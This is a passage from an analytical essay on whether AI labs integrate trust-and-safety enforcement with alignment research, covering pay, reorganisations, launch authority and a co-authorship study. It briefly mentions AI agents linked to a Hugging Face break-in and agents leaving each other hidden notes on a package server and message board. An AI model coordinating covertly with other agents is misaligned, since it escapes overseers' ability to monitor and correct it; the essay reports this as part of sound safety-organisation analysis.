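| Child-safety enforcement analyst | Safeguards (Trust & Safety) | $245,000–285,000 | $265,000 |
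| Cyber-harm enforcement analyst | Safeguards (Trust & Safety) | $285,000–330,000 | $307,500 |
| Machine-learning or research engineer, Safeguards | AI Research & Engineering | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 |

The engineer's pay range starts $20,000 above the top of the cyber analyst's. At the midpoints of their ranges, the engineer earns 60% more than the child-safety analyst (425 ÷ 265) and 38% more than the cyber analyst (425 ÷ 307.5). The undated advertisement for alignment researchers gives the same range as the engineer's. People who build defences against misuse therefore seem to earn as much as alignment researchers and considerably more than people who review the cases.

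Competition for machine-learning engineers could explain the whole gap. The jobs may also differ in seniority, and salary excludes equity, which can be worth a lot at an AI developer. The figures cover only a handful of jobs at one company, but they fit relabelling or a new specialism better than full integration.

The two enforcement jobs also differ in pay. The cyber analyst's salary range begins where the child-safety analyst's ends, although both jobs are in the same department and Anthropic calls child safety one of its highest priorities. The cyber job requires knowledge of offensive hacking techniques, which employers outside trust and safety also pay for. Fewer of those employers hire child-protection specialists.

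In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic listed a similar job for a Safeguards machine-learning engineer under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". It now lists these engineers under research. This may only be a reorganization of the careers page, but it puts the engineers and the reviewers in different departments when integration should be bringing them together.

### Who can delay a launch

Staff who find a problem have real power if they can delay a product's launch. Anthropic changed its computer-use tool before launch because of spam tests, but it does not report that the tests delayed the launch. With Fable 5, it chose to use a very broad biology classifier rather than wait for a more precise one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on catastrophic risks.

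OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because evaluators could not rule out a dangerous cyber capability, so researchers' measurements can slow a model down. None of these cases shows investigators or enforcement staff holding back a release on their own authority, which is some evidence that the work has not brought the two groups together. But the reason may be that most of their evidence comes from users, who get access only after launch.

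Outsiders know little about how such decisions are made. In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that one person, the leader of its Safety Advisory Group, was in effect responsible for every judgement about which protections a model needed. An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to know what the company had promised or who was working on it. That person may have seen little of the process, but if staff cannot see these decisions, they can hardly influence them.

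OpenAI changed its structure again in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice President of Research and Safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

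Supporters of integration can reasonably argue that misaligned behaviour starts in training, so a safety team under a research leader can reach the people who can fix it. An executive who oversees both safety and research can also settle disputes quickly. But that executive now has to weigh safety delays against research goals she is also responsible for. Before the merger, a disagreement between the two sides might have gone to someone higher up.

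News of the merger came out on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI's staff linked the Hugging Face break-in to their own agents, so the company cannot have designed it as a response. The merger also brings safety researchers closer to the people who train models rather than the people who investigate users, so it could narrow a divide within research but do little for trust and safety.

In August, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report, which the Financial Times has not withdrawn. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had research leaders for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro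 no longer leads the team and that this was understood to be the only change.

According to both accounts, separate senior staff now lead the work on biology and on cyber attacks. Constantin concluded in the first version of the article that no single team had the whole picture any more, but OpenAI's statement gives some reason to doubt this, since the leaders share a boss. Dividing the work by subject may even help bring the two groups together, because a biologist who evaluates models and an investigator looking into a suspicious biology account have more to discuss with each other than with a malware specialist. The risk comes from threats that don't fit any subject, such as agents quietly leaving each other notes on a package server.

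OpenAI has rearranged these functions several times since 2023, but neither the old organization charts nor the new ones show whether researchers respond when investigators contact them. Whether the company disbanded the team therefore matters less here than it seems to.

### What happens to everyday harms

Work on fraud and child abuse is a useful check because these problems existed long before AI models and attract less attention than bioweapons. If catastrophic misuse were drawing away the best people, work on fraud and child abuse would probably get worse first.

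Anthropic still works on traditional trust-and-safety harms. Its Safeguards staff compare images uploaded to its products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Outside experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health test Claude with difficult prompts to find weaknesses in the usage rules. Anthropic's job listing *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams* describes a full-time role on ordinary fraud. The company's August 2025 threat report (Anthropic, 2025) covers a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that invent identities. The Threat Intelligence team that produced it also pursues state hackers.

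New tools also address some of these harms. When a classifier flags a user as possibly producing spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions during the conversation to steer Claude's answer. Account summaries have also helped detect spam. Before releasing a model, developers can now test whether it will help with self-harm or child exploitation and use other models to grade its answers, much as alignment researchers test for deception.

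The most advanced methods are still used mostly against the most severe threats. Anthropic built and tested its combination of probe and stronger classifier mainly for dangerous weapons, while its child-safety work still uses hash matching, which platforms adopted years ago. Hash matching may be the right tool for images that keep circulating, but it does not help with abusive text or new images.

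Better evidence would include the number of staff working on each harm over several years and how often each detector misses something. If the fraud team stayed the same size while the number of users doubled, each member would have twice as many users to protect, even without a budget cut. Job advertisements show that Anthropic still recruits for this work, but not whether recruitment keeps up with growth in users.

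### Evidence from published research

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied a related divide. They asked whether researchers in AI safety, which includes alignment, work with researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and unfair treatment. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on one or both subjects, then looked at who had written papers together.

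Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics. The figure would have been about half if the two fields, which are similar in size, had mixed freely. Indirect links through shared colleagues were also rarer than expected. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were linked by five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

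The headline figure probably makes the divide look cleaner than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record that matched both sets of keywords. Yet the published percentages leave no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. For every collaboration between the fields, that means 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share within one field is then

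(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the headline figure exactly, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% omits the half of regular authors most likely to cross between fields. But one stray keyword could make an author's record mixed, so the 51% may exaggerate how many people work on both.

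They also warn that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% with randomly shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary tendency of a few prolific researchers to have many connections.

The study is only indirect evidence about staff at AI companies. AI ethics is a different field from trust and safety, although both deal with present harm to people. Trust-and-safety staff rarely publish at the 12 conferences, and the study excludes preprints and industry reports, so it would not have counted the summarisation project or the threat reports. Two people can also run an investigation together every week without writing a paper.

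The comparison with academics could understate or overstate the distance between the two groups at a lab. Academics in safety and ethics attend some of the same conferences, whereas an investigator and an alignment researcher may have none in common. But colleagues at a lab share an employer, a product and sometimes an emergency, as few academics do. The study gives some reason to doubt that cooperation will come about on its own, although it cannot show how well a company's deliberate efforts have worked.

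Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. A lab could similarly judge each classifier on which attacks it catches and which legitimate users it refuses. The researchers who train the classifier and the staff who handle appeals would then have the same target.

### A specialism between the groups

The evidence from Anthropic fits a new specialism better than it fits relabelling or integration. Relabelling describes much of the enforcement work but cannot explain the Safeguards Research Team or the investigators who measure uplift. That team fits integration well, but reviewers and engineers have very different pay, departments and entry requirements, which integration does not explain.

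The original groups also still describe their work by different time horizons. In the recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the Safeguards team says it concentrates on present-day and near-future harms. In its advertisement, Alignment Science stresses "risks from powerful future systems" and lists Safeguards research as one of seven topics. The other six include how to supervise models more capable than people and whether models might deserve moral consideration. A researcher could work on those topics for years without needing to know how a review queue works.

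New teams are still appearing between the two groups. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* describes a group that develops new safety methods and tests them on stored data and part of the live traffic. However, Anthropic places the group at the intersection of research and engineering rather than research and enforcement. Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* describes work at the intersection of AI safety and cyber security. Experience of tracking attackers is among the main things Anthropic looks for, but a background in AI safety is optional.

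Two specialisms may therefore be forming. One is made up of machine-learning researchers who have learned to build defences for real products. The other is made up of investigators who combine trust and safety with computer security and know enough about models to recognise a model's role in an attack. The two groups need each other, but they recruit from different places and could drift apart as their parent fields did.

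A defender of integration might reply that fields usually merge this way, with a few people learning both subjects and training others until the old boundary looks odd. That may happen here, but most of these specialist teams are too young for anyone to know. It would require their members to move into ordinary enforcement and alignment work and take their knowledge with them. If they stay, their colleagues on both sides can leave the other group's problems to them.

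A specialist team also adds another point where a warning can get lost. A team with expertise in both misuse and misalignment could have explained to OpenAI's July responders why the agents' message board mattered, but only if someone had told the team about the board.
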